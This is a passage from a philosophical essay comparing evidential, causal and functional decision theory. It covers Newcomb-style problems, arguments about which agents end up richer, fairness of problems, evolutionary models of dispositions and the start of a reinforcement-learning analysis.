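The EDT agent's blindfold is different because the predictor doesn't penalise looking. Someone who looks and then one-boxes nearly always gets the million, so the EDT agent loses by looking only because she will then take both boxes. She trusts her reasoning and will have more accurate beliefs after she looks, yet she pays to stop herself from acting on them. She evaluates her options differently before and after looking, and the blindfold is another way of binding herself.

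She can still defend the purchase. Ahmed and Salow discuss a related dispute about people who pay to avoid information because they are averse to risk. Critics say these people waste money, because they could have had the same gamble for free. One reply is that the free gamble was never really available to them, since they knew they would choose differently once informed. The EDT agent can likewise say that looking and then leaving box A behind was never a real option for her. McClennen would tell her to look and keep to her plan anyway, but she can accept that advice only if she already thinks an earlier plan should override what she now knows.

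Yudkowsky and Soares say they would probably endorse binding oneself in advance or refusing information if doing so were important for getting more utility. Their case for functional decision theory does not depend on either practice.

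## Comparing agents by how rich they end up

Long before functional decision theorists claimed to get more utility, evidential decision theorists made the same claim about Newcomb's problem, usually as a taunt to two-boxers: "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal decision theorists have several replies, but they devised most of them for an EDT agent and a closed box. Each reply therefore needs testing again on an agent who evaluates ex ante and can see into both boxes.

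### The argument and the standoff

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two agents who face Newcomb's problem every month for years. Eva follows EDT and takes one box, and Casey follows CDT and takes both. They forget each round before the next, so each always thinks she is making a one-off choice. Eva soon has far more money. The argument then runs:

- In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
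- The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT gives irrational advice.
- Therefore EDT gives rational advice there and CDT doesn't.

Wells rejects a simpler version, whose premise is that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Causal decision theorists have no reason to accept this premise, because "expected return" here means expected utility as an EDT agent calculates it. In the version above, everybody accepts that Eva is richer, but they disagree about why.

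Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978) argues instead that if a good predictor of behaviour richly rewards the people he expects to be irrational, then irrational people will get rich. David Lewis, another two-boxer, agreed in *'Why Ain'cha Rich?'* (1981). He said that two-boxers never chose to go without the million, because when they chose "there were no millions to be had".

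Lewis then asked whether one-boxers had to accept this explanation too. He imagined a predictor who leaves a million only for people who will make the choice that is irrational by EDT's standard. Such a problem turns out to be impossible. If one-boxing is the irrational choice, the predictor rewards one-boxers, so EDT recommends one-boxing, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises if two-boxing is irrational. If the two choices are tied, neither is irrational, so the predictor leaves no million for anyone. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the choices aren't tied after all.

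An EDT agent can therefore never expect, while she is choosing, that only people who choose irrationally by her standard will get the million. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem does expect this. Lewis concluded with regret that "it's a standoff", in which two-boxers can consistently deny that ending up poorer shows they chose irrationally, and one-boxers can consistently disagree.

The EDT agent loses this protection when she can see into the boxes, because she then takes both, and box B is usually empty. Lewis's proof doesn't help her, because it concerns someone who doesn't yet know whether the million is there. Greene holds that the wealth of EDT agents doesn't vindicate EDT, because EDT and CDT agents both tend to end up poor in a world of transparent Newcomb problems. The EDT agent can repeat Gibbard and Harper's reply, but then she can hardly go on taunting Casey.

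An updateless FDT agent keeps the protection even with visible boxes. If a predictor who models her announces that he will reward whichever policy FDT rejects in this problem, the announcement makes that policy best by her prior, so FDT no longer rejects it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any agent's choice is best by the score she maximises.

### Equal opportunities

Wells supports Gibbard and Harper's explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are as in Newcomb's problem, but the day before each choice someone looked at the agent and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judged that she had blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who doesn't, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but she gives up $1,000 every month and gains nothing by it. If one-boxers in Bluecomb tended to have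 blue eyes, followers of a theory that recommended one-boxing would be rich because of their eye color, not because of their choices.

Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with some neural property E, which most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Eva gets her money because she has E, just as Blue gets hers because of her eyes. Wells infers that we can judge agents' rationality by comparing their wealth only when they had an equal opportunity to succeed, so that differences in wealth don't reflect systematic differences in the circumstances in which they chose.

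When the boxes are visible, two-boxers do at least as well as one-boxers who see the same thing. In Viewcomb, a variant in which agents can pay not to look, the richest agents are those who look and still take one box. Wells calls their decision theory "the insane theory" and attributes their success to golden opportunities.

But we could also make the comparison equal by giving both kinds of agent the same predictor, with the same rule and accuracy, and letting it fill the boxes accordingly. One-boxers then average $979,010 more. This equalises the process that determines what the agents find, whereas Wells equalises what they find.

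Wells prefers his comparison because an agent's circumstances are outside her control, and we don't blame people for bad luck. However, he uses Lewis's definition, on which circumstances specify how the things an agent cares about depend *causally* on what she does now. An FDT agent agrees that her act doesn't cause the box to be full, but she thinks its contents depend on her decision function, because somebody filled it after predicting her. So she doesn't regard the contents as just a matter of luck.

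Bluecomb doesn't help us choose between them. An FDT agent takes both boxes there, because her decision function doesn't affect the colour of her eyes. She would do the same in the brain-scan case if E merely gave people a taste for one-boxing, as the lesion gives them a taste for smoking. If the scan allowed the predictor to follow her reasoning, she would take one box. Wells has shown that wealth can come from luck, but to apply this to a predictor who models the agent, he has to assume that she can't influence the prediction.

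Ahmed, an evidential decision theorist, gives another argument against the idea of a missing opportunity in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* (2019). He uses the term "opportunity defence" for the reply that two-boxers who made a thousand never had an opportunity to make more. He compares it with the cases that Harry Frankfurt introduced into the debate about free will. In a typical one, a man does something of his own accord, while a bystander stands ready to force him if he wavers but never has to act. Many philosophers say that the bystander deprives the man of any opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who uses the opportunity defence must reject this claim, which commits them to a position in the debate about free will.

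Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, argues that the wealth argument leads to deadlock, much as Lewis had thought. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, instead has a two-boxer propose that the mark of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with. This fits the causal outlook well, since nobody who takes the boxes creates the million. A one-boxer will object that this measure assumes the causal outlook.

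### A coin toss that EDT agents lose

Wells also looks for a case in which EDT agents end up poorer even though opportunities are equal by his own standard. In Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, buy it for $3,000.

A predictor then forecasts whether she will buy it, and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the bill and he expects her to buy, he turns it off. Otherwise he tosses a coin. The agent can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. If the predictor is always right, the average results are:

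| | Sees the light on | Sees the light off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the box | +$3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Takes it for free | +$2,667 | −$4,000 | +$1,000 |

Once Eva, an EDT agent, has seen whether the light is on or off, buying the box has an evidential expected value about $333 higher than not buying it. She knows in advance that she will buy the box if she looks, so she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Casey, a CDT agent, looks, ignores the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Eva can't blame the predictor for ending up poorer, because the coin gave her the cheque as often as it gave it to Casey.

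Defenders of EDT might say that Eva's only trouble is that she can't bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so this inability can't explain why Eva does worse.

This happens because Eva updates on the light. Updateless FDT and EDT agents both look, see that no policy affects the toss, and take the box for free, as Casey does. The case is therefore evidence against combining ex post evaluation with an evidential link, but it doesn't support ex post evaluation in general or count against FDT.

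Ahmed disputes even the verdict on EDT. His reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, maintains that Wells hasn't described a decision problem for which his main claim is true. Ahmed derives four problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. The table shows why an argument about equality might continue. Both kinds of agent get the cheque half the time, but only a quarter of buyers see the light on, compared with three-quarters of those who take the box for free. If we compared only agents who had seen the same light, the buyers would do better.

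### Testing theories like medicines

Greene defends judging decision theories by their results. He calls a theory "success-first" if its purpose is to tie rationality more closely to success, whatever account of expected utility that requires. In his view, a decision theorist should work like a pharmacist, who tests a medicine by its effects rather than deducing its merits from axioms.

He takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms win a prize if they both name the same side of a coin. Standard game theory treats the two sides alike, so players who follow it pick at random and win half the time. In practice, a large majority of people say "heads" and do much better. Schelling concluded that a rule is rational if it is the best people can find, however they justify it.

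Decision theorists test options in imagined cases, but what it is rational for an agent to do depends on her beliefs, and it isn't obvious how to experiment on a belief. Greene's solution is to describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the case needs, imagine a situation in which they are accurate, and work out how often each option would succeed in it. For example, if a gambler has every reason to think a coin is fair, we would judge her by how her bets do on fair coins, even if her actual coin is loaded.

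The experimenter must still decide what to vary. Two-boxing wins if she varies acts, while one-boxing wins if she varies theories. Greene adds that an evidential decision theorist could run another kind of trial that fixes only what is evidentially independent of the act. In the ordinary problem, the prediction can then vary, and one-boxers do better. With visible boxes, the agent already knows the contents, so they stay fixed and two-boxers do better. Greene thinks the real disagreement between the causal decision theorist and people who one-box with visible boxes is about what to vary, and that arguing over expected utility is a distraction.

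His diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Suppose a doctor sees patients who arrive late. Each latecomer benefits, but her habit may lead more people to come late. One study could measure the effect of seeing a latecomer and another the effect of being known to see them, and their results wouldn't conflict. The doctor with a latecomer in front of her would still have to decide which study bears on her choice. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of the volume that contains Greene's essay, most of the contributors apply the notion of rationality primarily to choices, while Greene and a few others explore applying it to dispositions.

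### Readings of "utility achieved"

Yudkowsky and Soares don't always measure utility in the same way. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill collects passages from their paper and finds several readings. Each leaves something open:

| How they measure utility | What this leaves open |
|---|---|
| By what agents who follow FDT get | What sort of world they live in |
| By the average if an agent faces a problem repeatedly | What stays fixed between repetitions |
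| In expectation | Whose probabilities, and at what time |
| By what theories tend to achieve in practice | Which problems people meet in practice |
| By results in fair problems | Which problems are fair |
| By results in possible worlds other than the agent's own | Which worlds to count |

The gaps affect which agent ends up richer in the transparent Newcomb problem. The one-boxer gets more on average if the predictor examines the agent afresh before each repetition, but the two-boxer gets $1,000 more every time if each repetition starts with a full box. Demski's criterion, expected utility calculated with the problem's prior, fills the gap in the third row, but it does so by choosing the ex ante standpoint.

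MacAskill thinks that when Yudkowsky and Soares say FDT agents do better, they most often mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime. As an illustration, they say that whatever decision theory you hold, you would be delighted to learn that a daughter you love follows FDT, and that it would be strange to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she adopted the correct theory and did worse.

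MacAskill replies that which theory he hoped his daughter followed would depend on what he knew. Suppose a predictor who died long ago left her some opaque boxes. If he didn't know what was in them, he would hope that she followed EDT or FDT. If he did know and she didn't, he would hope that she followed CDT. A father who knows that box B is full would rather she came home with $1,001,000 than with $1,000,000. And if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that she followed any other theory.

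The daughter example is therefore no more neutral than the others. A parent hopes for a one-boxer if the prediction hasn't been made yet, but for a two-boxer if he has looked inside the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares need a parent who hasn't looked to advise one-boxing, even to a daughter who has looked.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best in every problem, so they limit their claim to fair problems. Their informal definition of a fair problem requires that the agent's beliefs be accurate and that the outcome depend only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They report that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival theory.

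Gibbard and Harper would say that Newcomb's predictor is unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with "alphabetical decision theory", which tells an agent to choose whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does badly in nearly every case, but very well if a predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it. We can dismiss that success because we know from other cases that the theory is bad. To dismiss the success of one-boxing in the same way, we would already have to know that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point in dispute. Besides, the alphabetical predictor rewards people for how they reach their decisions, while Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, for whatever reason.

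This is a good answer to the charge that Newcomb's problem is arbitrary, but it doesn't answer Wells, who can accept that the predictor cares only about decisions and still say that two-boxers had no million available to take.

In June 2026, a critic on LessWrong disputed the claim that FDT agents do better. The critic wrote that in the actual world, academic philosophers will think you silly if you adopt FDT, which will make you sad and so give you less utility. The critic also imagined a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT. A commenter replied that one can invent such a world for any theory, which is why defenders of FDT call these problems unfair. The commenter added that FDT wins in fair problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

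The commenter is right that a law against believing a theory has no bearing on whether its advice is good. But the reply narrows "FDT gets the most utility" to "FDT gets the most utility in fair problems", and the second claim is only as clear as the notion of fairness. The hitchhiker case doesn't make it clearer, because critics of FDT agree that people who pay get more rides but deny that this gives someone already in the city a reason to pay.

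The critic also claimed that EDT agents do better in the smoking lesion, since people who refrain from smoking are healthier. Whether they do better depends on how people come to hold their theories. If we assigned theories at random, the lesion would be equally common among EDT and FDT agents, and the FDT agents would also have the pleasure of smoking. If people with the lesion were drawn to theories that let them smoke, the EDT agents would be healthier, but not because they followed EDT.

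Yudkowsky and Soares admit in a footnote that they can't yet define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona, their FDT agent, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while agents who follow CDT or EDT may win. The punisher looks only at what people do, so the problem seems to meet the informal definition of fairness, but it is plainly unfair to her. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing Fiona's result in this game with a CDT agent's result in a game that punishes people for acting like his copy. But they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists.

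Schwarz raises a more basic difficulty in *On Functional Decision Theory* when he asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" only on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means that nothing outside the agent's control may matter, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff depends on what is already in the box. FDT agents do best when "depends" has the sense that FDT gives it, because they choose whatever has the best results in that sense. That would explain why Yudkowsky and Soares have found no fair problem in which an FDT agent loses.

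### Newcomb's Revenge

Newcomb's Revenge is a test case for the qualifier "in the dilemma at hand", because it rewards people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Yudkowsky and Soares set it aside because such cases punish an agent for what she would do in a different problem.

Schwarz doesn't see why the Revenge should be any less fair than the original. He says that in both, a demon gives a million to people with a disposition it favours. But in the original, the disposition concerns the choice the agent is now making, so she can get the million by choosing a certain way. In the Revenge, no choice she makes will help. This difference will seem unimportant to someone who thinks that her choice in the original can't help either, because the box is already full or empty.

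The restriction also depends on where one problem stops and another begins. Suppose that a fair coin, tossed before any demon examines the agent, decides which of the two problems she will face. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge. With demons who are right 99% of the time, the averages are:

| In the original problem she | Average in the original | Average in the Revenge | Overall average |
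|---|---|---|---|
| takes one box | $990,000 | $11,000 | $500,500 |
| takes both boxes | $11,000 | $991,000 | $501,000 |

Together, the two problems form a single problem whose outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, so it is fair by the informal definition. The better policy is to take both boxes throughout. An FDT agent who chooses whole policies would adopt it, and no other agent would do better. But she would then take both boxes in the original problem because of a demon she can see she isn't facing.

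One can also define the dilemma more narrowly, so that it begins when the agent sees that box B is full. From then on, her payoff depends only on which boxes she takes, and a two-boxer gets $1,000 more than a one-boxer. FDT's defenders will object that this leaves out the predictor, and Schwarz will answer that the predictor has already made his prediction. Whether FDT agents win in the transparent Newcomb problem therefore depends on whether the problem starts before or after the prediction.

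### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, from *On Functional Decision Theory*, someone is deciding whether to have children, who she is sure would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. She would rather live miserably than never have existed.

Suppose that never existing is worth 0 to her, a miserable life with children is worth 60, and a happy life without them is worth 100. Let q be the probability that she would never have been born if FDT had recommended childlessness. An FDT agent values having children at 60 and staying childless at 100 × (1 − q), so she has children if q is above 0.4. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happy. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives in this case.

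The case has the same structure as the transparent Newcomb problem, with existence in place of the full box. The agent can see that she exists, and ex post, childlessness is better by 40. Only an agent who declines to update on her own existence would give up those 40 points to secure it.

Defenders of FDT have answered that Schwarz doesn't compare like with like. His CDT agent exists only because her father followed FDT and had her. If each agent's father had followed the same theory as his child, the CDT agent's father would have stayed childless and she would have got 0, while the FDT agent would still have got 60. This resembles the proposal to match Fiona's game with one aimed at a CDT agent, and it has the same problem, since nobody has a general rule for what to match. An engineer who could choose only the daughter's theory would give her CDT, but one who could choose a theory for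 the whole family, before any of them had decided, would give them FDT.

Recommending that the daughter have children requires evaluating ex ante, from before her birth, and also accepting that her father's decision can depend on the function she will later use to make hers. With only the first, an updateless CDT agent, who scores policies by what they cause, would also stay childless, because her father had made his choice by the time she had a policy.

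## What evolution selects for

Schwarz accepts that an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build should consider which situations each kind would end up in. Natural selection has a similar effect on human beings. An inherited disposition spreads if the people who have it leave more descendants on average than those who lack it. The average includes the travellers who died in the desert as well as those who reached the city. If payers leave more descendants than non-payers, they will come to outnumber them, even though the few non-payers who get a ride do better than any payer. Defenders of FDT can cite this as a comparison whose outcome doesn't depend on a theory of rational choice.

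### Selection as averaging

Let f_π(x) be the fraction of people with disposition π who find themselves in situation x, and let v(x, π) be the average number of children those people leave. The disposition as a whole then averages

W(π) = Σₓ f_π(x) · v(x, π)

The formula for the average number of children that people with a disposition have is the same as the formula for the ex ante value of a policy, with frequencies in place of prior probabilities and children in place of utility. A situation that the disposition prevents counts for little because few people who have the disposition ever face that situation.

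Using frequencies avoids some of the trouble over choosing a prior. No-mega and the spirit who rewards people for burning money add nothing to the sum, however probable someone thought they were, because nobody has met them. But the result then depends on which situations people's ancestors faced.

The average is also the wrong measure when everyone shares the same luck. Suppose people who refuse to pay Omega leave one child each, while payers leave three after heads and an average of 0.2 after tails, because losing the $100 ruins them. If Omega tosses a separate coin for each person, payers average 1.6 children and their numbers grow by 60% a generation. If one toss decides the outcome for a whole generation, heads triples the number of payers and tails cuts it to a fifth. One of each leaves 60% of the original number, so payers die out in the long run despite their higher average.

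*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a model of this kind, published by Brennan and Lo in 2011, to study copies of an AI system that all face the same situation at once. Selection in the model favours the behaviour with the highest long-run growth. This is still an ex ante evaluation, because one can calculate the growth rate before the toss by averaging the logarithm of the number of children. But the disposition that spreads may not be the one with the highest expected utility, as the agent itself would calculate it.

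### Payers, non-payers and drivers

A small model shows when payers spread. Drivers pass travellers who are stranded in a desert, this time a less deadly one. Travellers are payers or non-payers, and children take after their parents. A traveller whom the driver leaves behind has one child on average. A ride adds b children and paying for it subtracts c, where b is greater than c. The driver reads each traveller's disposition correctly with probability d and gives a ride to anyone he takes for a payer. The two kinds average

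Payers: W_P = 1 + d(b − c)

Non-payers: W_N = 1 + (1 − d)b

If x is the payers' share of the population, their share in the next generation is

x′ = x · W_P / (x · W_P + (1 − x) · W_N)

Biologists call this a replicator model. The ratio of payers to non-payers grows by a factor of W_P / W_N each generation, so payers spread when d(b − c) is greater than (1 − d)b, that is, when

d > b / (2b − c)

With Parfit's stakes, the threshold is the same 50.03% as in the ex ante calculation. If a ride adds three children and paying costs one, it is 60%:

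| Chance d of a correct reading | Payers' children | Non-payers' children | Payers' share after 10 generations, starting from half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 91% |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1.3 | over 99.9% |

At d = 0.5 the driver predicts no better than chance, so payers and non-payers get rides equally often. Non-payers do better because they save the fare. Raising the value of the ride, b, doesn't change this, because it helps both kinds equally.

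The model assumes that the driver always acts on his reading, which a sensible driver wouldn't do. Suppose the detour costs him half the fare, so that he stops only for people who will probably pay, and that d is 0.9. If payers make up less than 10% of travellers, someone who looks like a payer is probably a non-payer he has misread, so he stops for nobody. Neither kind then has an advantage, and payers can spread only by luck. If payers make up more than 90%, someone who looks like a non-payer is probably a payer, so he stops for everyone and non-payers gain. If they start above 10%, the payers' share therefore settles at about 90%, and some non-payers survive because most travellers pay.

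### Evolving a conscience

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that emotions such as guilt can make a person keep a promise when keeping it no longer benefits her, and that other people will trust her if they can tell she has these emotions. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes Frank's 1987 model, in which a conscience serves as a commitment device and imperfect signals let others infer who is likely to keep a commitment.

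In 1992, Güth and Yaari gave the idea a general form, which Güth later called the "indirect evolutionary approach". Each person chooses rationally given her own preferences, but what she prefers may differ from what helps her reproduce. Her preferences determine her behaviour, which determines how many children she has, and the children inherit her preferences. *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (Güth 1995) applies this to retaliation. Retaliating after an attack comes too late to prevent the damage, yet people with an incentive to retaliate can be more successful than people without one.

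The results resemble the ex ante verdicts on promises and threats. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, look at two games in which players move in turn. In the trust game, one player decides whether to hand over money that will grow in value, and the other then decides whether to give some back. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other refuses. A player who always chose what was best for her from that point on would give nothing back and accept any positive offer. They argue that commitment can lead evolution to favor other behavior, even if nobody meets the same person twice. In their view, this explains honesty and sincerity as well as anger and vengefulness.

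All this depends heavily on whether other people can detect the preferences. According to *Smart Transformations* (2015), the indirect approach "leads to no new results" if they can't. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) warns of mimics, who signal a preference for cooperation and then cheat the people who trust them. It therefore lets the ability to deceive evolve alongside the preferences. In the desert, mimics are travellers who look like payers but keep their money. If they get rides as often as payers do, they have more children, and payers decline even if d was close to 1 before mimics appeared.

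Some later models depend less on people observing each other's preferences. In Herold's *Carrot or Stick* (2010), preferences for rewarding friendly behaviour and punishing hostile behaviour can survive even when nobody can observe them, provided that people interact in separate groups and adjust to the group they are in. The preference for rewarding survives only alongside selfish people, whereas the preference for punishing either vanishes or takes over. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), people choose whom to play with, and neither selfish preferences nor preferences for the most efficient outcome always prevail. Selfish people are hard to exploit, but they can get stuck in arrangements that are bad for all of them. None of this work implies that evolution regularly produces the ex ante optimal policy, though it can do so if dispositions are visible enough and hard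 to fake.

### Meeting one's own kind

A cooperative disposition can also spread because cooperators meet one another more often than chance would predict. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, he gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. Suppose a fraction r of each player's encounters are with his own kind and the rest are with people picked at random, of whom a share x are cooperators. The averages are

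Cooperators: 1 + 6r + 6(1 − r)x

Defectors: 4 + 6(1 − r)x

Cooperators' average payoff exceeds defectors' by 6r − 3, so cooperators spread if r is above one half, whatever their share of the population. With random meetings, r is zero and defectors' average payoff is higher by 3.

One calculates these averages from the probability of meeting a cooperator *given* one's own type. An EDT agent calculates the same way. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Brian Skyrms argued that Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of evidential decision theory, provides the correct framework for evolution with correlated encounters. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he discusses how evolution sometimes supports rational choice and sometimes doesn't.

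A causal calculation gives the same answer, so this result doesn't by itself favour one-boxers. Whatever the other player does, cooperating costs the cooperator 3 and gives the other player 6. Suppose someone chooses by what her act causes, but values each unit the other player gets at r units of her own. She cooperates if 6r is greater than 3, which is the same condition. Biologists call this Hamilton's rule, where r is the degree of relatedness. The match is exact because the cost and the benefit don't depend on what the other player does. *Hamilton Meets Causal Decision Theory* argues that although two standard ways of modelling the evolution of altruism are mathematically equivalent, only the one that uses inclusive fitness, which counts an animal's effects on its relatives, has an unambiguous causal reading.

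A selfish EDT agent and a CDT agent who cares about her partner therefore do equally well here. Selection could produce either of them.

### Topper's simulations

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Noah Topper set functional and causal decision theorists against each other because he wanted to settle the matter by experiment instead of philosophical argument. In each generation, simulated agents play a game many times, and 1% of them reproduce, with high scorers more likely to be chosen. Another 0.1% change type at random.

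One game is the prisoner's dilemma above, played by defectors (who stand in for CDT agents), unconditional cooperators and FDT agents. Before playing, each agent gets a signal of the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal identifies the other as an FDT agent, since they will probably reason alike, and otherwise defects. With equal numbers of each type, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1, and FDT agents take over. When the signal is right 60% of the time or less, FDT agents always defect and do exactly as well as CDT agents. When CDT agents start as a large majority, FDT agents take over only if there are mutations. Without mutations, CDT agents continue to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one, much as rare payers can't spread when drivers allow for misreadings.

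These agents can't fake their signals. If they could, a mimic who always defected but gave the FDT signal 90% of the time would average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 against a population of FDT agents. The FDT agents average 6.7 against one another, so mimics would spread until the signal was no longer worth trusting.

The transparent Newcomb problem tests ex ante evaluation, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't, because an updateful FDT agent would cooperate with her twin too. Topper's version of the Newcomb problem puts $10,000 in box B and $1,000 in box A, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. FDT agents average $9,910 a round and CDT agents $1,100. FDT spreads so fast that after 200 generations it makes no difference whether every agent followed CDT at the start.

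Topper then ran the problem six times with random prizes and a random accuracy above one half, and FDT quickly took over in three of the runs. This roughly matches the formula for payers, where b is the prize in box B and c is the prize in box A. If he drew both prizes from the same range and put the larger in box B, one-boxing is the better policy in about 61% of cases. In the other cases, FDT agents take both boxes like everyone else.

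The formula and the simulation agree because both average over everyone with a given disposition. Two-boxers already accept that average, so the simulation gives them no reason to change their minds. It is more useful for showing how accurate predictions must be for FDT agents to do better, and that these agents gain nothing from their theory when nobody can predict their choices.

### Changing what agents care about

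Schwarz expects the objection that evolution should have favoured the choices he calls irrational, since blackmail and prisoner's dilemmas have often come up in our history. He answers that selection could have changed people's preferences and left their decision rule alone. If Twinky cares about her clone's prison sentence as much as her own, silence is at least as good as confessing whatever the clone does. If the clone confesses, they serve ten years between them whether or not Twinky confesses too. A man proud enough to prefer ruin to paying a blackmailer refuses to pay, and people who know this don't blackmail him. Schwarz would build "a CDT agent who cares what happens to others". This agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise in worlds like ours.

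Conscience is a serious rival explanation because it can make the best act after the observation the same as the best policy before it. For example, a hitchhiker who would hate to betray her rescuer updates and evaluates acts by their effects, yet she leaves as many children as a selfish updateless agent would.

James, the commenter who had disputed Schwarz's blackmail case, objected that adding things to the utility function abandons the distinction between goals and strategies. He compared thought experiments to the tests that programmers run on code, and said a decision theory should pass them whatever goals it is given. This is a fair point, since a decision theory should also apply to purely selfish people. Schwarz even allows that such people might do better over a lifetime if they followed FDT. But James's point doesn't count against Schwarz's explanation of how human beings came to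 cooperate, because evolution can change our goals.

To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which the feeling is present without a predictor, or a predictor without anything to arouse the feeling. In the table, a selfish FDT agent faces the same problems as a CDT agent who minds cheating a rescuer, or giving in to a blackmailer, as much as losing $5,000:

| Case | Selfish FDT agent | CDT agent with feelings |
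|---|---|---|
| A machine rescues only people who would burn $1,000 on arrival | Burns it | Keeps it |
| A driver who can't read anybody asks for the $1,000 she was promised | Keeps it | Pays |
| An accurate blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $1,000,000 | Refuses | Pays |
| A blackmailer who writes to people at random demands $1,000 and threatens a loss of $4,000 | Pays | Refuses |

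The FDT agent's choice depends on the predictor's accuracy, while the other agent's depends on what she feels and how much is at stake. Real people are probably more like the second agent. Many would repay a driver who couldn't read faces, and hardly anyone would burn money for a machine. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person might follow an FDT-like rule as a crude habit and apply it even where there is no predictor.

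*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* assumes that complicated strategies carry a fitness penalty. In a single game, this penalty favours people who always do the same thing, so one game can't show whether a fixed habit of paying came from gratitude or from calculation. Across many games, one general concern for others may carry a smaller penalty than a separate response for each situation, which offers some support for Schwarz's explanation.

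### From selected to rational

Even if evolution had produced FDT agents, it wouldn't follow that they choose rationally. Selection favours having descendants, which may not be what the agent wants. In Procreation, the miserable FDT agent's way of choosing will spread and the happy, childless CDT agent's will disappear, but this gives a person who cares about her own happiness no reason to have children.

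A defender of FDT can answer that the contest should count the agent's own utility instead of children. The result is then the ex ante average again, and the reference to evolution adds nothing.

A traveller in the desert benefits from looking like a payer. A commenter on Schwarz's post made a similar point in 2020, suggesting that in his examples it is better only to be *considered* irrational. Schwarz replied that there is also a sense in which it would be better to actually be irrational, since the predictor would then very likely have filled the box. He is right if others read dispositions accurately. Payers spread in the model because a traveller who planned to cheat would probably give himself away. But suppose a payer reaches the city and keeps the money in a momentary lapse that her children won't inherit. She has more children than she would have had by paying, and her disposition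 is just as visible in the desert as before. So the model doesn't show that each act of paying benefits the payer, even when benefit is measured in descendants.

Evolution might still bear on how far to trust intuitions. If the feeling that one should pay the driver evolved because being trustworthy helped our ancestors prosper, people would have it whether or not paying is rational. A causal decision theorist could use this to explain away the intuition for paying. But the feeling that one should take both visible boxes has a similar explanation, since our ancestors almost never gained anything by leaving useful things behind.

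## What learning by trial and reward selects for

Natural selection favors or disfavors an inherited disposition based on everything that happens to the people who have it. Learning by trial and reward within a lifetime does not always lead to the same disposition. Given enough practice against Newcomb's predictor and the same rewards, some ways of learning teach people to leave box A behind, but some of the most widely used ones teach them to take both boxes.

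Computer scientists call this kind of learning reinforcement learning. The learner, usually a program, makes an observation, chooses an act and receives a numerical reward. It then becomes more likely to repeat acts that brought high rewards. Its policy usually gives each act a probability, because the learner has to try an act to find out what reward it brings.

### Two learners at the visible boxes

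Suppose a learner plays the transparent Newcomb problem many times, and let p be the probability that it takes only box B when it sees that B is full. Before each round, the predictor runs a copy of the learner's current policy on the input "box B is full" and fills the box if the copy takes only box B, so B is full with probability p. The learner's own choice is a separate draw from the same policy. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the learner always takes both boxes when B is empty.

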